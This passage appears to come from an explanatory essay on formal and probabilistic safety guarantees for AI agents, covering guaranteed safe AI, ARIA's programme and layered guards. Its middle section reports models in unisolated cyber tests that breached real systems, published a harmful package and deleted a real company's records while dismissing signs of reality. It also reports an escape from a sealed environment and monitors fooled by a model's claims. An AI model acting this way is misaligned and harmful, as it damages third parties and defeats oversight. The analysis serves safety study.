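A backup makes route B safe only if the agent really can't delete that backup. Every guarantee depends on conditions like this one, and the operator's true risk includes the chance that one of them is false:

Pr(harm) ≤ δ + Pr(some condition is false),

where δ is the risk that the guarantee allows when its conditions hold. For a worst-case limit, δ is zero. If there is a 1% chance that some condition is false, the total is 1% under a worst-case limit and 1.1% under a probabilistic limit of 0.1%. Lowering δ further would achieve little, while checking the conditions could achieve a lot. Which conditions matter most depends on the kind of limit.

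### Unsafe states and missing facts

Both kinds of limit use a set of unsafe states, so an error in that set undermines both. For example, if a state counts as unsafe only when a live file is gone, a shield built on this definition would not block an agent from overwriting a live file with an empty one, which destroys the contents but leaves the file in existence. Methods calibrated on past tasks have a small advantage, because a person labelling the records can mark the overwriting as harm even if nobody foresaw it. However, these methods depend on accurate records, and an agent may be able to tamper with those.

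Leaving a relevant fact out of the model is a bigger problem for probabilistic limits than for worst-case ones. Suppose the model doesn't record which folders contain junctions. A worst-case analysis can assume that any deletion might destroy live files, which is too strict but still sound. But no single probability is right for every folder. If 2% of all folders contain junctions, the average risk per unchecked deletion is 2%, but in an archive where half the folders contain them, it is 50%. A robust limit covers the archive only if its uncertainty set includes a 50% risk. Baheri and Wei's test on logs can reveal some missing facts but can't rule out others.

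### Incomplete lists and wrong descriptions

An incomplete list of possible outcomes is more likely to invalidate a worst-case guarantee than a probabilistic one. Suppose engineers leave the one-in-a-billion disk fault out of the folder agent's model. Over 1,000 actions, the risk from that fault is one in a million. The claim that the agent can never destroy live files is then false, but a claim that the risk is at most 0.1% may well remain true, because most computed bounds are somewhat higher than the actual risk.

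A probabilistic guarantee may tolerate a missing outcome if that outcome is rare, but not if an attacker can cause it at will. Some probabilistic limits, such as Baheri and Wei's certificate, need a complete list of possible outcomes, as worst-case guarantees do. A tester who runs whole tasks and counts the failures doesn't need one.

Wrong tool descriptions also tend to undermine worst-case guarantees more than probabilistic ones. Suppose the documentation says that deleted folders go to a recycle bin, but the bin empties itself when it is full. A proof based on the documentation would treat every deletion as reversible, whereas tests of the real tool might reveal that some are permanent. If the supplier later changes the tool, the test results become unreliable too, but a proof remains valid if the new version matches the description it was based on.

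### Changes after deployment

A change in how often particular situations occur mainly threatens probabilistic limits. If the share of folders with junctions rises from 2% to 20%, the risk over 100 deletions rises from 0.2% to 2% for the filter that misses one junction in 1,000, but a filter that traces every path exactly is unaffected. Thresholds calibrated on old records are also vulnerable, because new tasks are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones.

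A worst-case guarantee fails when a change makes new actions possible, such as when an administrator gives the agent a second tool that bypasses the filter. Probabilistic guarantees fail in this case too, because neither kind covers actions that the filter never receives.

### Tests that were not isolated

In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a model tries to break into a fictional organization's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure their full ability, so the tests were safe only if the test machines were cut off from the internet. Isolation is a worst-case limit because nothing the model does can reach an outside system without a connection.

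The machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. Neither company knew the connection was open, and the prompts stated that the models had no internet access.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems. In one incident, a model published a harmful software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In another, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records from a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

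The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered none until July, when it searched its records after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. It had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts. The July search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had led to incidents, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

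Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards dismissing evidence that the systems were real, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers reran parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

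A probabilistic limit based on Anthropic's earlier tests would also have failed, because those tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. In a simulated exercise of this kind, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

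Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now requires an isolation check before every evaluation, and a classifier blocks escape attempts and ends the task. Prompts should now forbid internet use instead of stating that there is no internet access.

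In OpenAI's case, models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, so checking the configuration would not have been enough. In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), 420 scientists call for developers to disconnect models from the internet by default if they are capable of cyberattacks, and for an international body to record containment failures. Such records could help estimate how often isolation fails, which operators currently have to guess.

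### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues propose stating such conditions explicitly. Their world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the folder agent, the world model could describe the file system, the specification could be that no live file may be lost, and the proof could be about the path-tracing filter.

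The framework doesn't require certainty. A specification can cap the probability of harm, and a bound from a numerical method with a known rate of convergence also counts as a guarantee. One of the more ambitious examples is a DNA synthesis machine that makes a sequence only if the risk of harmful uses is below a conservative bound.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. They proposed that AI programs carry proofs of their own safety, and that hardware run only programs with valid proofs. DNA synthesizers and drones would need similar proofs before operating. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

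### Which objections apply to software?

Critics object that a proof covers a mathematical description rather than the world where harm happens. Engineers used formal verification on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proof ruled out certain design errors, but it didn't cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer.

The gap is much wider in biology. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of how it could affect a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The model would also need data about the body's initial state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated* says such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

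Asking for a probabilistic bound instead of certainty doesn't solve this problem. Calculating the bound from a model requires a model nearly as good as the one needed to prove complete safety. Estimating it by counting failures requires trials, and nobody can run trials that might start a pandemic.

Omohundro replies that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones whose safety is provable. He points out that the known laws of physics cover everyday conditions, and that engineering disciplines already have formal models and design rules. His main aim is to protect infrastructure with software, cryptography and hardware that a specified class of attackers provably can't break. An untrusted AI could supply a design and its proof, and a trusted program could check the proof with little computation. Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems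 at human PhD level by 2026, and AI systems have since surpassed that level.

This reply is convincing for software but not for biology. We can know the laws of physics without knowing the state of a particular body or having a practical way to compute its future. Better theorem proving helps only once there is a model to prove something about.

The folder agent's filter, by contrast, needs only the file system's rules and the current files, which a program can read exactly. Evidence also suggests that narrow software proofs remain useful in physical machines. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites a US defence research project in which formally verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

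Two objections still apply to software. First, the proof may not describe the system that is actually running, as with Anthropic's supposedly isolated test machines. Second, the agent may affect systems that the operator doesn't control. An operator can prove that an agent sends only correctly formed queries to an outside database, but proving that no such query will trigger an unknown fault there would require a complete model of that system. Proving that an agent contacts only approved addresses is therefore much easier than proving that it never harms anyone else's computer.

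### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, the largest public attempt discussed in these debates to put these ideas into practice, has moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on the programme, which began in 2024. ARIA originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI proposes.

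Ammann, the programme's director, says it changed course because AI advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus of its applied work. The programme will now produce less evidence than planned about guarantees for physical systems, though neither reason implies that such guarantees are impossible.

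In December 2026, ARIA was inviting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions. A separate team will attack each finished system, which could expose false assumptions behind the proof. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists an active project at the University of Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

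### Simple guards around an untrusted model

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call guaranteed safe AI speculative. They argue that nobody currently understands trained models well enough to rule out faults in them, so safety should depend on the parts around the model. In their approach, a simpler guard checks what the AI system does, with further guards or backups behind it. If a guard uses AI, a simpler one checks it, and the last guard is a conventional component that engineers can analyse thoroughly. The path-tracing filter would be a conventional guard of this kind.

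This approach is weakest where a guard has to interpret its surroundings. A filter can read a file path exactly, but a guard for a self-driving car needs AI to detect other vehicles, and a filter for confidential emails needs a classifier. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem and also point out that recovering after a failure does not work when the harm is irreversible.

Extra guards add little if they fail in the same cases, as with repeated runs of the same redaction tool. Anthropic found a shared failure when it tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. The classifiers that normally block cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents.

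### Three layers, each with its own probability

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home:

- Before the robot observes anything, the user layer checks its plan against the request, the rules and ethical constraints.
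- Once there is sensor data, the operational layer checks whether conditions are within the range for which engineers certified the robot. It might block a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way.
- While the robot moves, the functional layer prevents collisions and excessive force.

Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then by the union bound the probability that all of them hold is at least

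p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If three layers each have a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that all three succeed is at least 97%. To get the exact figure, multiply the probability that the first layer succeeds by the probability that the second succeeds if the first has, and then by the probability that the third succeeds if both others have.

The paper also offers a supposedly tighter bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This bound can overstate safety. Suppose all three layers fail in the same 1% of cases. Each of the three pairs then fails together 1% of the time, so the formula gives 97% + 3% = 100%, but the true figure is 99%. The formula does not subtract the probability that all three fail at once. Adding only the two largest pair probabilities gives a valid bound of 99%.

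Each of the three layers in this design covers a different danger, so the robot is unsafe if any one of them fails. Overlapping failures therefore make the design safer. If the failures coincide, the robot is unsafe in 1% of cases instead of about 3%. Overlapping failures would make a set of backup guards less safe.

The proposal's main weakness is that nobody can yet supply the probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's steps depend on one another, that the same instruction can lead to different plans, and that every new model requires new estimates. In standard reasoning of this kind, a guarantee also no longer applies once its assumption is false. They propose guarantees that weaken gradually as conditions depart from the assumptions, but this requires a measure of how much two plans differ in meaning, and none exists yet.

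The claim that three layers are necessary is also weaker than it sounds, because the argument for it supports three kinds of check, which an operator could put in one program. For example, a single filter for the folder agent could check the user's request, the current files and the exact command just before each deletion. Bensalem and colleagues would count this as three stages inside one component.
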